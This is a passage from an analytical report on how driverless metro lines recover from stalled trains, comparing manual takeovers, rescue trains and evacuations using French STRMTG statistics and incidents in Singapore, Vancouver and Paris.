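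A train driven at 18 km/h reaches a station a kilometre away in a little over three minutes, compared with more than 12 minutes on foot. No automatic system checks for a train ahead, so the driver must be able to stop within the distance they can see. Giving up that protection seems reasonable for one short trip, provided controllers have cleared the track ahead.

### Driving from the control room

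The British rules also allow an authorised operator to drive a failed train remotely, with a clear view of the track ahead and a preset maximum speed. This would avoid much of the delay, because staff would not have to travel to the train. In 2007 METRO Magazine reported that staff could control Copenhagen's trains manually from the control centre, but it did not specify whether that meant driving by live video or just sending commands.

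Remote driving appears to be much less developed than sending someone to the train. Europe's Rail's *Documentation of use cases for Remote Driving* (2025) reports that European railway companies working on it jointly could find no existing set of use cases to build on. In their draft, a remote driver takes full control when the automation degrades, and also does ordinary jobs that the automation does not yet cover, such as bringing a train from the depot to a station. The draft is mainly for main-line railways, where the distances make it expensive to keep staff near every train. A metro with attendants a few stations apart has less need of remote driving, which would not work anyway if the train had stopped because it lost its radio link.

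### Rescue trains and batteries

A train that cannot move under its own control may still roll, so another train can push or pull it. The main difficulty is that a driver pushing from behind cannot see the track ahead. The Office of Rail and Road therefore requires that the driver have clear information about the way ahead, for example from the failed train's cameras or from an assistant at its front who is in direct contact with the driver.

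Coupling also takes time. Staff have to join the trains and release the brakes that the protection system applied, and on some Singapore trains they can reach the levers and valves for this only from the track. The authority plans to move them within easier reach. In three of the 15 disruptions in 2025, another train had to haul out a stalled one. Two of the three were on the North-South Line, where trains have drivers, so trains with drivers sometimes need rescuing too.

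On 22 October 2024, SMRT used a rescue train on the Bukit Panjang line, a driverless light railway with rubber-tyred trains. The Ministry of Transport's *Oral Reply by Minister for Transport Chee Hong Tat to Parliamentary Questions* (2024) gives the times. A train stalled just before Teck Whye station at about 5.08 pm. SMRT started a shuttle on the other track at 5.19 and sent an empty train to couple with the stalled one. By 5.40, about 32 minutes after the stall, all the passengers had got off at the station platform.

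The empty pair then set off for the depot and stalled as well. According to the authority's initial findings, a gear had failed and one pair of wheels could not turn normally. Friction against the track deflated the tyres, the carriage sank until a bar underneath it touched the power rail, and the damage tripped the power supply. SMRT ended the shuttle at around 10 p.m., an hour and a half early, and worked through the night to repair the rail.

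Moving a train before anyone knows why it stopped can evidently make matters worse. But SMRT had first let the passengers off at a platform and brought an empty rescue train, so the second stall trapped nobody.

A loss of power needs a different solution, because the rescue train would probably be stuck in the same unpowered section. Newer trains on Singapore's North-South and East-West Lines, and those for the future Jurong Region Line, have batteries that can take them to the nearest station without power from the track. The taskforce wants batteries on all new trains. They would not help with a seized wheel or a fault in the protection equipment, but they remove one of the most common reasons for putting people on the track.

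In Singapore and Sydney, staff try to move a failed train first and evacuate it only if they can't. The Office of Rail and Road lists manual driving, remote driving and rescue trains as ways of recovering a failed train "following evacuation of passengers", which, read literally, puts evacuation first. The list probably describes emergencies in which people have already left, because the rule about plans for stalled trains lets staff either recover a train or evacuate it. But an operator writing procedures from the list alone could put passengers on the track more often than necessary.

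### Evacuation as the last resort

Singapore's transport ministry calls evacuation onto the track a last resort, for trains that staff cannot move within a reasonable time and for emergencies such as fire or smoke. Even when the alternative is an hour in a stopped train, walking passengers a few hundred metres along the track is difficult because it requires measures on the rest of the line.

According to the Ministry of Transport's *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* (2018), the operator must first halt trains and switch off traction power in the affected zone. Passengers hear announcements that help is coming. Staff then travel to the train, explain how to get out and where to walk to avoid trackside equipment, and lead everyone to the nearest station. They help passengers in wheelchairs, with assistance from other passengers. More recently,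 the ministry has also sent officers from the civil defence force, the city's fire and rescue service, to trains stalled between stations.

The British rules add that the emergency doors should normally open on the less dangerous side, and only when the train is stationary and cannot move off by itself. If passengers lose patience and force a door, the brakes must come on, the power must go off, and controllers must be able to stop other trains quickly. Because passengers can start an evacuation that the control centre did not want, keeping them informed over the voice link is part of recovering the train.

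Even one person on the track can stop trains. When a drunk passenger fell from a platform on the Bukit Panjang line in October 2025, staff cut the traction power at the station and the control centre stopped trains in the sector (Lok, 2025, *Drunk passenger fell onto LRT track in Bukit Panjang on Oct 27*).

Once passengers are on the track, staff cannot quickly reverse an evacuation. At 7.34pm on 14 October 2020, a power failure stranded three Circle Line trains in tunnels. SMRT judged that it could not restore power quickly and began leading passengers out at 7.59pm, according to the timeline in The Straits Times' *What caused the 3-line MRT disruption on Oct 14* (2020). The supply came back one minute later, but SMRT did not switch the traction power back on, presumably because people were already walking through the tunnels.

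The walk took less than 20 minutes, and trains began to run again at about 8.43, according to the Land Transport Authority's *Report on Power Disruption along the North-South and East-West Lines* (2020). Waiting another minute or two might have saved perhaps half an hour, but SMRT had already waited 25 minutes, and no one could have known that the power was about to return. The same failure hit the two older lines, where lightning forced staff to suspend the evacuation of the last train. Its passengers did not get off until 9.43.

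### Forty-eight people on the Bukit Panjang line

The line also had an evacuation on 24 May 2022, when a train stopped between Keat Hong and South View stations. Mothership (2022), a Singapore news site, published accounts from SMRT and several passengers.

| Time | What happened | Minutes since the stop |
|---|---|---|
| 9.05 | Train fault | 0 |
| 9.21 | SMRT tells the public about the delay | 16 |
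| about 9.40 | Staff begin helping the 48 passengers off | 35 |
| about 9.50 | All 48 reach Keat Hong station | 45 |
| about 12.00 | Faulty train leaves for the depot | 175 |
| 12.05 | Normal service resumes | 180 |

SMRT said it could not push the faulty train out immediately, so it spent the first 35 minutes trying to avoid an evacuation. The evacuation walk took about ten minutes. After the last passenger was safe, it took more than two hours to clear the train and restore normal service. A shuttle and a loop service kept part of the line running, and SMRT put the extra travel time at up to ten minutes.

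Reports differ on how quickly help arrived. Mothership reported that SMRT deployed staff within five minutes, while the Singapore broadcaster CNA, in a report reprinted by the Borneo Bulletin, said they were on site within five minutes. The difference matters for anyone using the case to set a response target, because staff who set off at 9.10 could have reached the train much later.

Passengers also disagreed with the company about conditions on board. Two complained of poor ventilation, and one of them described thick white smoke and a strange smell. SMRT said the lights and air conditioning had stayed on. If there was smoke, Singapore's present policy would treat the stop as an emergency, and 35 minutes would be a long time to leave people on board. In its statement, SMRT described only a train fault, and nobody needed medical attention.

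The Office of Rail and Road says each operator must have an evacuation plan ready, with timings and a safe place for passengers to go, such as a station or another train. The operator must be able to keep control and get people out promptly at least as well as it could with staff on the train. This is demanding when the nearest attendant is ten minutes away, because staff on board could start immediately. The operator has to make up for the delay with announcements, cameras and well-placed staff, or show that the first ten minutes would have been spent diagnosing the fault anyway.

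That last argument does not work for a fire on the train, when waiting is the dangerous choice. On Copenhagen's City Circle Line, the planned response begins before an attendant or the fire brigade arrives. Passengers leave the stopped train for the walkway and follow the evacuation signs, while fans draw the smoke the other way, according to CFPA Europe's *Unique safety system protects passengers in the Copenhagen underground* (2015).

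## How often do people have to step in?

On France's driverless metro lines, staff take over a train by hand at most about once a year per train, and they walk passengers out between stations less often. Remote resets are probably far more common, but operators do not publish figures for them.

The French figures are the best public record because one authority collects them from lines with and without drivers. STRMTG, the government's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport such as metros and trams, publishes them in an annual safety report. The latest edition, *Rapport annuel 2024* (Fasquel, 2025), covers 33 lines in six urban areas, made up of 31 metro lines and two lines of the RER, the regional express railway that crosses Paris. Operators report the events themselves.

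### Manual takeovers

A takeover counts in the statistics when the automatic control malfunctions and a member of staff has to drive. It must happen during passenger service, though the train may be empty. Drills and training runs do not count, and neither do takeovers on stretches of line that the operator is temporarily running by hand. That last exclusion could matter a good deal, because a French operator might reasonably leave out an episode like the one on Singapore's North East Line in February 2025, when a signalling fault forced staff to drive every train for two hours.

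Fasquel plots the takeover rate as a curve without printing the values, but the scale ends at 14 takeovers per million train-kilometres, so the rate was no higher than that in any year from 2015 to 2024. On driverless lines the rate has risen significantly since 2020. Fasquel suggests this is because some control systems are getting old, while new ones need debugging after they enter service. Both explanations seem plausible. Lille replaced the control system on its first line in November 2024, and Rennes opened a second driverless line in 2022.

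The same chart has a curve for lines with drivers, which stays very low and has risen only slightly since 2018. The two curves count different kinds of takeover, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of removing the driver. On driverless lines, the chart counts takeovers in which staff drive with the automatic protection system still active. On lines with drivers, it counts only those in which the driver continues without that protection. If automatic driving fails and someone carries on by hand under protection, the takeover is therefore counted on a driverless line but not on a line with drivers.

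### What the rate means for one train

The rate is easier to picture for a single train:

takeovers per train per year = takeovers per million km × million km per train per year.

Lille is a convenient example because both of its metro lines are driverless. Its 143 trains ran 12.08 million km in 2024, an average of about 84,500 km each. At the ceiling of 14 takeovers per million km, that is about 1.2 takeovers per train per year.

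This assumes that Lille's trains need a person as often as driverless trains elsewhere in France, and that the whole fleet shares the running equally. If a tenth of the trains were always in the workshop, each of the others would need a driver about 1.3 times a year. The true rate is presumably lower, since 14 is the upper limit of the chart's scale. At half that limit, a train would need a driver about once every 20 months.

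Lille as a whole would have at most about 170 takeovers a year, or one every two days. If Codra's figure still holds, the control room handles some 700 calls a day, so there would be about 1,500 calls for every takeover at that rate. All 14 French driverless lines, which ran about 49 million km in 2024, would together have at most 690 takeovers a year, or slightly less than one a week per line.

Operators keep attendants spread along a line around the clock so that each stoppage is short. A job that comes up once a week would not justify that staffing on its own. The number of attendants therefore depends much more on distances and response times than on the takeover rate, and a line that halved its takeovers could not safely halve its attendants.

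### Evacuations between stations

The French count includes an evacuation if at least one passenger steps down onto the track or the walkway beside it. Fasquel gives totals for all metro and RER lines together. The last column below shows those totals divided by the distance trains ran.

| Year | Evacuations | Million train-km | Evacuations per million km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 140 | 97.6 | 1.43 |
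| 2016 | 148 | 98.5 | 1.50 |
| 2017 | 155 | 97.7 | 1.59 |
| 2018 | 180 | 97.3 | 1.85 |
| 2019 | 144 | 93.3 | 1.54 |
| 2020 | 103 | 85.2 | 1.21 |
| 2021 | 144 | 94.3 | 1.53 |
| 2022 | 266 | 98.8 | 2.69 |
| 2023 | 203 | 101.1 | 2.01 |
| 2024 | 184 | 105.2 | 1.75 |

The rate was 22% higher in 2024 than in 2015, but well below its 2022 peak. The 2018 figure may be too low because one network could not report all its events that year.

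In 2024 there was about one evacuation for every 570,000 km nationally. At that rate, a Lille train would be evacuated about once every seven years. If driverless lines evacuate trains at the national rate, they have at most eight manual takeovers for each evacuation, so evacuation is not vastly rarer than takeover, even though it is supposed to be the last resort.

Staff order and supervise most evacuations, and in the rest passengers pull an alarm and get out by themselves. STRMTG (2020) counted 108 organised evacuations and 34 spontaneous ones in 2019, and STRMTG (2021) counted 88 organised and 16 spontaneous in 2020. In 2024 there were 161 organised and 22 spontaneous. Between 2019 and 2024, the share that passengers started fell from about a quarter to an eighth, while the number that operators ordered rose by half. These figures can't show whether operators became quicker to evacuate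 or simply had more trains they could not move.

Operators classed only 20 of the 1,667 evacuations in the ten years to 2024 as having gone badly, which for STRMTG means panic, an injury or something similar. Eleven of the 20 happened in 2022. Ten people were hurt in the 20 evacuations, all in 2017 and 2018. Operators are judging their own work, so the number of injuries is probably a better guide than the number of bad evacuations.

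Under STRMTG's definition, an event counts as one evacuation even if it empties several trains. On 1 February 2024, for example, a passenger in Toulouse pulled an evacuation handle after a train missed a station, and more than 1,000 people had to leave eight trains.

STRMTG has also published a much lower figure. Its *Étude sur les évacuations des métros automatiques* (2025), slides on a study of mass evacuations, gives an average of 40 evacuations between stations a year over ten years. The slides don't name the networks covered, but the minutes of the meeting where they were presented, *Journées d’échanges tramways et métro 2025* (Le Roy and Fasquel, 2025), describe the statistics as evacuations in tunnels on France's metro networks. The figure cannot cover all the evacuations in the annual report, which average 167 a year, and leaving out the RER and the open-air sections would hardly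 account for the difference.

The study was about automatic metros, so the figure of 40 may cover driverless lines only. If so, the rate would be at least 0.8 evacuations per million km, since those lines ran 49 million km in 2024 and presumably less in earlier years. But the slides also mention mass evacuations on RER A, which has drivers. Until STRMTG explains the number, the annual totals are safer to use.

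An evacuation disrupts the line for much longer than the walk takes. *Rapport annuel 2023* (Fasquel, Passelaigue and Trovero, 2024) puts the average disruption at about two hours and nine minutes in both 2022 and 2023, up from one hour and 23 minutes in 2021. The average fell in 2024. These figures measure disruption to service, and passengers may spend much less time on the train, as in the 2022 evacuation on Singapore's Bukit Panjang line.

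### Do driverless lines need more evacuations?

Driverless lines probably don't have many more evacuations than lines with drivers, if any more. Fasquel reports that organised evacuations are more frequent on lines with drivers. Evacuations per million km fell at every grade of automation in 2024, after a general rise since 2019. The scale on her chart of rates by grade ends at 6, so driverless lines had at most six evacuations per million km each year from 2019 to 2024.

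The data behind this comparison are shaky. The same chart's scale ran to 50 in the previous edition, so someone must have corrected the figures heavily since. In that edition, Fasquel and colleagues also wrote that evacuations on driverless lines had risen more than any others in 2023, but wrote of the next chart that the GoA4 rate had fallen. The two charts may count different kinds of evacuation, but Fasquel and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

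Even with perfect data, the two groups of metro lines would be hard to compare, because they differ in much more than whether they have drivers. The figures below are for 2024 and exclude the RER.

| | Driverless lines | Lines with drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of lines | 14 | 17 |
| Share of route length | 46% | 54% |
| Share of train-kilometres | 53% | 47% |
| Share of passenger journeys | 43% | 57% |
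| Journeys per train-kilometre (calculated) | about 18 | about 27 |
| Lines on rubber tyres | 14 | 5 |
| Lines with platform doors | 12 | 1, at some stations only |

Nine of the driverless lines use VAL, the system that began in Lille, or its successor. They are in Lille, Toulouse and Rennes and at the two Paris airports. The other five are lines 1, 4 and 14 in Paris and two lines in Lyon.

VAL trains are generally smaller than other metro trains and run more often, so they cover more kilometres to carry the same number of passengers. This makes any rate per train-kilometre look better. If the two groups evacuated trains equally often per kilometre, the driverless lines would still have 50% more evacuations per passenger journey. A planner deciding how many attendants to hire needs the rate per kilometre, while a passenger would care more about the rate per journey.

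Platform doors also favour the driverless group. In 2024 operators recorded 4,280 deliberate intrusions on lines without platform doors and 79 on lines with them. Staff have to stop trains for an intruder whether or not the trains have drivers, so a driverless line with doors avoids many interventions unrelated to its software.

The effect of tyres is harder to allow for. All the French lines with steel wheels have drivers, so comparing driverless lines with all the others also means comparing rubber tyres with steel wheels. It would be fairer to compare the driverless lines with only the five rubber-tyred lines that have drivers. Fasquel does this for passenger falls inside trains and finds fewer on the driverless lines, but she doesn't do it for evacuations.

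A line's age also matters, and a single line can distort the total. Rennes closed its new driverless line after a fault in the guidance system on 3 January 2024 and did not reopen it until June. The line had no evacuations during those months because it carried no passengers. Fasquel calls comparisons between networks meaningless because lines differ so much in their equipment and operation. That seems right for ranking cities, but a large and steady difference between the two groups would still be worth investigating.

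### Obstacles and smoke

France counts obstacle detections mainly for driverless lines, to measure how well operators keep the track sealed. The rate stayed below two per million km from 2015 to 2024 and has generally declined. Over the distance that driverless trains ran in 2024, that would mean fewer than about 98 detections nationwide.

Many of the objects come from the railway itself. Night crews leave toolboxes and work lamps behind, trains lose parts, and panes fall out of platform doors. Other causes include branches, animals, a fallen icicle, and things that vandals throw onto the track, such as chairs and fire extinguishers. The first train of the day, which runs without passengers, finds most of them. The count should leave out people on the track and false alarms, but it may include some false alarms because Fasquel lists faulty sensors among the causes.

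Across all French metro and RER lines, staff dealt with 623 minor smoke incidents in 2024 without calling the fire brigade, up from 451 in 2023. The 2024 figure is about six per million km, more than three times the evacuation rate.

### What availability leaves out

Most operators report results that passengers can recognise, such as the share of planned service that ran. Copenhagen ran 99.3% of its planned service in 2025, which is a good result, but that figure doesn't measure how many times people stepped in to achieve it.

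Suppose a line runs a train every three minutes in each direction for 20 hours a day, or 292,000 departures a year. At 99.3% availability, about 2,040 of them don't run. An evacuation that closes the whole line for two hours and nine minutes cancels 86 departures, so about 24 such evacuations would account for all the losses. So would 2,040 small faults that each cancel one departure. Availability would be the same in both cases, but the staff's work would be very different.

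Interventions that work quickly do not lower the availability score. If a controller clears a fault before the next train is due, every departure still runs, and a train with an attendant at the console would presumably count as a normal departure too. High availability can therefore mean that the equipment rarely fails, or that it fails often and the staff are very good at dealing with it. Anyone who wanted to run a similar line with fewer staff would need to know which.

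Singapore's Land Transport Authority instead publishes the average distance trains run between delays of more than five minutes, with a target of one million kilometres. Its network figure includes the North-South and East-West lines, which have drivers, so it doesn't measure driverless running alone. It also leaves out any fault that staff fix within five minutes.

France had an evacuation every 570,000 km in 2024, and an evacuation nearly always causes a delay of more than five minutes. Evacuations alone would make France miss Singapore's target. The French lines may be less reliable, but the two authorities may also count different causes of delay.

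### The interventions that nobody publishes

Remote resets are the most important gap in the data, because they take up controllers' time even when passengers notice nothing. No metro operator appears to publish how many its control centre makes per train or per kilometre. The French reporting rules cover falls, smoke, intrusions, evacuations and takeovers, but not remote resets.

Under the rules, operators should track emergency braking and, where possible, its causes, but Fasquel gives no national rate for it. A rate would be useful because many resets presumably follow an emergency stop. The French figures also have no separate category for rescue trains. They have none for the time staff take to reach a train either, so we can't use them to check how often operators meet a target like Copenhagen's ten minutes.

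Operators probably already have much of this information. Control systems normally log controllers' commands, and the British rules require a written record before a train can continue after an obstacle stop. Publishing the number of resets and how long each took would show how much of a driverless line's reliability comes from the people in the control room.

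## What happens when many trains need help at once?

One fault can stop many driverless trains at once, and a line rarely has enough attendants on duty to reach them all quickly. Service can resume within minutes if controllers can restart the trains together from the control centre. Otherwise, passengers begin to open the doors and walk after about half an hour, and recovery takes hours.

When one fault leaves many trains needing help at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure. On a metro it usually starts in something that all the trains share, such as the power supply, the signalling or the computers in the control centre. France's rate of at most about one takeover per train per year is an average over many faults. It isn't enough on its own to decide how many staff a line needs, because trains on the same line don't always fail one at a time. A fault in a single train can also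 stop others, because the protection system halts any train that would come too close to it.

### Seventeen trains on the Circle Line

At about 8.15 am on 11 February 2025, a train on Singapore's driverless Circle Line briefly lost contact with the signalling equipment beside the track. It stopped, as the safety rules require, and the trains near it stopped too, to keep their distance. In all, 17 trains stopped between Paya Lebar and Marymount stations. The Ministry of Transport told parliament that SMRT withdrew the affected train and carried out safety checks, and that trains began to move again at 8.20.

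Five minutes is quick for 17 trains. It was possible because the other 16 apparently had power and working equipment, and were only waiting until the signalling could again keep them a safe distance apart. Once it could, nobody needed to visit them.

Getting back to normal took longer, though the minister did not say how long. As SMRT restored the service, the central supervision software became less responsive. A similar problem had occurred in September 2024, and the manufacturer, Alstom, had since developed a patch, which was ready to go live on 15 February, four days after the disruption. The ministry did not explain the slowdown, but restarting many trains probably gives the software more to do than routine running does. If so, it will tend to be slowest when controllers most need it.

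The Land Transport Authority first reported that the signalling fault led to a loss of power, but investigators later found that the power had never failed. The correction matters because no software can restart a train that has no power.

### Two power failures in August 2025

Six months later, two other driverless railways in Singapore did lose power. The Land Transport Authority (2025) traced the first failure to the Sengkang depot substation, which supplies the North East Line and the Sengkang-Punggol light railway. It has two switchboards, connected so that each can back up the other.

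On 12 August a faulty voltage transformer sent a surge of current through Switchboard 2. A fuse blew, which should have cut off the current, but a loose cable was touching the transformer's metal panel, so the current kept flowing and damaged the switchboard. Because the two switchboards were connected so that each could back up the other, the fault also affected Switchboard 1, which disconnected itself to avoid the same damage. Parts of both railways then lost power.

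Staff gradually restored service that day using another backup supply, and the next morning they reconnected Switchboard 1 and ran trains normally. Switchboard 2 was still out of use on 15 August, when a power cable failed between Farmway and Kupang stations on the light railway. Switchboard 2 could normally have supplied backup power, but without it the whole light railway lost power.

Trains did not run again until the afternoon because, the authority explained, staff first had to get all the passengers safely off them. On the Circle Line in February, by contrast, the 16 trains without faults could continue with passengers aboard. A loss of power therefore causes two delays, one while engineers restore the supply and another while staff clear people from the trains and the track. SMRT faced the second delay in October 2020, when it started leading passengers through the tunnels a minute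 before power returned.

### Seven attendants and 17 trains

A rough calculation, which is only an illustration, shows how badly ordinary staffing fits such an event. Take a line like Copenhagen's in 2014, with 34 trains and 22 stations. At three stations to a patrol section, about seven attendants are on patrol. Now suppose that one fault stops 17 trains, as on the Circle Line, that every train needs a visit, and that each visit takes 20 minutes including travel:

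rounds of visits = 17 ÷ 7 = 2.4, so 3 rounds

time to reach and restart every train = 3 × 20 = 60 minutes.

The attendants deal with seven trains in the first 20 minutes and seven more in the next 20, and the last three trains wait an hour. This is probably optimistic, because attendants normally ride trains to get around and the trains have stopped. If the control centre can restart all 17 trains together, the attendants aren't needed.

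Now compare the work that separate faults create on the same line. The average number of attendants busy at any moment is

trains × faults per train per hour × hours per fault.

At the French upper limit of about 1.2 takeovers per train per year, 34 trains need about 41 takeovers a year. At 20 minutes each, that is less than 14 hours of work, so on average about 0.0016 attendants are busy. If the faults were independent and spread evenly over the day, a second one would begin before staff had finished with the first about once in 16 years. The common-cause event requires 17 visits at once, which is 340 minutes of work, or about as much as five months of ordinary takeovers.

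Attendants also have other work to do. McNeil Management Services' *Independent Review* (2014) of SkyTrain, Vancouver's driverless metro, counted about 450 alarms a month from the sensors that detect people and objects on the track at stations. An attendant had to go and check each one, which took between three minutes and a little over 15. At 15 minutes each, the checks would have taken about 112 hours a month. SkyTrain ran for some 660 hours a month, so on average the alarms would have taken up about one-sixth of one attendant's time. SkyTrain had 40 or more attendants and supervisors on duty.

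Neither line has enough spare capacity to help half its fleet at once. Both still seem heavily overstaffed for their average load, because attendants have to be spread along the line.

To visit all 17 trains in one round, the line in the example would need ten more attendants on duty at all hours. At the six to ten employees per position found in Copenhagen and Paris, the operator would have to hire 60 to 100 more people. For comparison, Copenhagen had about 90 stewards in total. Nearly all the extra employees would be spare on nearly every day of the year.

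The example also assumes, too pessimistically, that every stopped train needs its own visit. Gary McNeil, the transport executive who wrote the Vancouver review, pointed out that when trains run close together, nearly half are at platforms when the line stops. Passengers on those trains can walk off. That leaves about nine of the 17 trains between stations, which seven attendants could visit in two rounds, or 40 minutes. That is still longer than passengers seem willing to wait.

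### Vancouver's two shutdowns

SkyTrain has run without drivers since 1986. In 2014 its Expo and Millennium lines had 33 stations, 49 km of track and up to 58 trains in service. Each of four computers in the control centre directed the trains in one zone, and the trains stopped if their computer lost contact with them. This happened twice in five days, and TransLink, the regional transport authority, asked McNeil to find out why recovery had taken so long.

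| | 17 July 2014 | 21 July 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | Circuit board in one of the four computers | Power to all four computers |
| Trains stopped | 4.38 pm | 12.25 pm |
| Computers working again | 7.50 pm | 1.13 pm |
| Last passengers off the trains | 6.38 pm | About three hours after the stop |
| Normal service | 10.33 pm | 5.17 pm |
| Attendants and supervisors on duty | More than 40 | More than 45 |

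On 17 July the only sign of the fault was a light that blinked more slowly than usual. Maintenance staff removed the circuit board, which was more than 20 years old, and found that the connectors on the newer spares did not fit. They eventually took a board from a training simulator.

The second shutdown began with an electrician working alone on a power panel in the control centre during service hours. He was doing non-urgent work to prepare for a new line. At 12.12 pm his uninsulated screwdriver caused a short circuit, which cut off the control room's lights, telephones, radio, public address system and most of its screens.

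The trains kept running, and one monitor still showed them, but the staff dealing with the emergency assumed everything had stopped. They decided that resetting the main switch could do no further harm, but the reset cut power to the four computers and stopped every train where it stood. McNeil noted that if staff had known the trains were still moving, they could have used an existing procedure to bring them all to stations first.

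#### Why a short failure lasted for hours

The computers were working again 48 minutes after they lost power on 21 July, but normal service took another four hours. After a shutdown, the computers no longer knew where the trains were. Staff had to find each train, check that the track was clear, drive the train by hand over a loop in the track that let the computer recognise it, and enter it into the system. This had taken up to ten minutes per train, and between the two shutdowns staff found ways to do it in five. With 58 trains that is still

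58 × 5 minutes = 290 minutes, or nearly five hours.

The two SkyTrain shutdowns had unrelated causes, but both lasted so long because the system could not restart trains automatically. The supplier had offered that feature when SkyTrain upgraded its control software in 1994, but the version installed did not include it. Vancouver's separate Canada Line, which opened in 2009, has the feature.

#### Passengers who did not wait

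On both days, some passengers began leaving the trains without permission about 30 minutes after they stopped. The Canadian Press' *Vancouver's SkyTrain Requires Millions In Upgrades To Prevent System-Wide Shutdowns* (2014) describes people prying doors open and walking along the elevated track back to stations, beside the electrified rails.

Both days were warm, with outside temperatures above 20°C, and the older trains had no air conditioning. When a sensor reported an open door, controllers had no cameras to tell them whether anyone had got out, so they had to cut the power to that section. That also switched off the ventilation in every other train there, giving more passengers a reason to leave. On 21 July the control room had lost the door alarms as well, and staff cut the power everywhere. McNeil estimated that when passengers let themselves out of even one train, service could take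 more than an hour to return to normal.

On 17 July the first attendant reached a train 24 minutes after the stop, when many passengers were only a few minutes from losing patience. Staff were short, but SkyTrain's rules also let only one train be driven by hand at a time, so an attendant at the controls of a working train might have to wait for another train to reach a station. Some passengers waited for nearly two hours.

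McNeil was probably right that SkyTrain had too few staff to attend to all its trains and stations in an emergency. But if half of the 58 trains were at platforms, about 29 were between stations, and SkyTrain had 40 to 45 people to send to them. Many of those people went to stations instead and helped passengers off trains that were already at platforms. The same workforce could have done much better if staff had gone to the stranded trains first and a rule had allowed several trains to move.

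Nobody was hurt in either shutdown. The trains had stopped safely and the passengers had a walkway. McNeil credited the system for this, though the safe outcome also depended on daylight and good weather.

#### What McNeil recommended

Of McNeil's 20 recommendations, the most relevant to a mass stoppage were to buy the automatic restart, let staff drive several trains by hand at once, and give the control computers their own protected power supply. He also wanted work on critical control equipment done only when the line was closed, and the telephones, radio and public address system separated so that one circuit could no longer disable all three.

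He proposed that staff should be able to reach any station within about ten minutes and any stopped train within about 20. The second target would put an attendant at the train before passengers begin to leave. He budgeted 1 million Canadian dollars a year for the extra staff. The automatic restart would have a one-time cost of about 5 million dollars. He estimated that putting an employee on every train instead would add almost 20 million dollars a year to an operating budget of 107 million.

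TransLink (2014) accepted all 20 recommendations, at an estimated cost of 71 million dollars. Carrying them all out would take five years, according to Global News' *Five things to know about TransLink’s report on its recent troubles*. McNeil listed two as already complete, the ban on critical work during service hours and announcements telling passengers that some train windows open. SkyTrain had also begun making announcements every two to three minutes during a delay and was revising the rule on manual driving. These were sensible first steps, but accepting the recommendations doesn't show that the next shutdown would be shorter.

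### Paris, summer 2018

Paris's driverless Line 1 had a similar failure on the evening of 31 July 2018. At about 8.10 pm a train broke down between two stations in the central Marais district. stol.it's *Tausende Fahrgäste stecken bei Hitze in Pariser Metro fest*, a report from an Italian news site, gives the account of the operator, RATP, which had to stop 12 more trains as a result. After about half an hour, passengers in several trains set off alarms, and the system automatically cut the power to much of the line, which also shut off the ventilation.

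Nearly the same thing happened in Vancouver, although the Paris trains were in a tunnel. The original fault affected one train. The line stopped because the trains behind it had to wait, and the stoppage led to an evacuation because passengers on those trains lost patience.

Many passengers then walked along the tracks in the dark to the next station, according to 1815.ch's *Hunderte Passagiere nach Panne aus Pariser Metro gebracht*. This Swiss report counts passengers from at least eight trains. Thirteen had stopped, but the others may have been at platforms or reached them later.

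RATP said that 200 staff had been involved, but passengers quoted in The Local's *Power cut leaves hundreds stranded in sweltering Paris Metro trains* (2018) said they had received no help. Both accounts may be true, since 200 people spread along a line with 13 stopped trains would still leave many passengers without anyone in sight. One passenger, who was close to a station, thought prompt information would have eased the anxiety. Others described a wait of an hour and a half and a temperature of 60°C. The temperature must be an exaggeration, but videos showed passengers drenched in sweat, and a pregnant woman reportedly fainted.

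### The French study of mass evacuations

The transport minister reacted publicly that August, which led STRMTG to start a national study of how to prevent and manage such evacuations. It presented the results in June 2025. Several mass evacuations took place between 2016 and 2023 on Lines 1, 4 and 14 and on RER A, some involving several thousand people.

STRMTG defines a mass evacuation by how many people and trains are involved, how badly the event affects the line, and whether something complicates the response, such as a flood of alarms reaching the control centre. It sets no fixed number of passengers. Passengers with reduced mobility add to the difficulty. On a train without staff, the operator can only guess how many people have to get out and how long it will take.

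The study gives several reasons for expecting the problem to grow:

- More lines run without drivers, and the distances between stations are getting longer.
- Trains are getting bigger. Those on the RER and on the Grand Paris Express, the new driverless lines around Paris, carry between 500 and 2,000 people.
- Automatic control systems are becoming more complex and need a long period of adjustment.
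- These systems often fall back to their safe state, which leaves trains standing in tunnels.
- Lines are accessible to wheelchair users, who need individual help to get out.

The fourth reason is a problem for the whole design, because the French rules treat an evacuation as irreversible once a passenger pulls the evacuation handle between stations. Evacuating eight trains this way would put 4,000 people in the tunnels if each train carried 500, or 16,000 if each carried 2,000.

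STRMTG wrote 19 good-practice sheets. Twelve are about prevention and cover the reliability of the control system, how well the operator understands its technology, staff organisation and equipment. Five are about managing an evacuation: when to decide on one, how to talk to passengers, how to help those with reduced mobility, and how to prevent panic. The last two are about limiting the damage afterwards and learning from it. The emphasis on prevention seems right, because after half an hour the passengers may decide what happens next, rather than the controllers.

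The service is turning the sheets into a guide for both metros and the RER, with examples from operators. It will also ask operators to report separately any evacuation that involves many trains or passengers. That should fill a gap in the French statistics, in which the emptying of eight trains in Toulouse in 2024 counts as one evacuation. It is too early to know whether the guidance reduces evacuations. The presentation ended with advice for passengers on a stopped train, which included not pulling the handle, reassuring others and carrying water, though the last item had a question mark.

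### What would help, and does it work?

Singapore's Rail Reliability Taskforce drew up the most detailed recent programme after the 15 disruptions of July to September 2025. Its remit, set out in the Land Transport Authority's *LTA and Rail Operators Establish Rail Reliability Taskforce to Address Service Disruptions* (2025), included speeding up recovery by taking passengers off trains less often.

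The Land Transport Authority's *Rail Reliability Taskforce Submits its Recommendations* (2025) reports that the incidents had unrelated causes, but that more backup and bypass systems would help trains keep running, or resume sooner, after a minor fault. Land Transport Guru lists all 15 incidents, on lines with and without drivers. Nine began in shared power or signalling equipment, four in a single train and two in a set of points. Although the faults may have had different origins, some of the incidents were connected. The North East Line and the light railway lost power on 12 August through the same fault, which the list counts twice. The outage on 15 August then spread to the whole light railway because the damage from three days before had used up backups.

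The Land Transport Authority planned to give the Sengkang depot a second supply direct from the national grid by the end of 2025. In February 2026 it added plans to upgrade the depot's existing supply and build more substations, and said it would explore a dedicated backup supply for the North East Line. The August 2025 failures are the closest thing to a test of separate supplies. On 12 August a backup was available, and trains ran again the same day even though a switchboard was badly damaged. Three days later the backup was out of use, and one broken cable stopped the whole light railway. A second supply helps only if the same fault can't disable both, so a separate connection to the grid should help more than a third switchboard linked to the other two.

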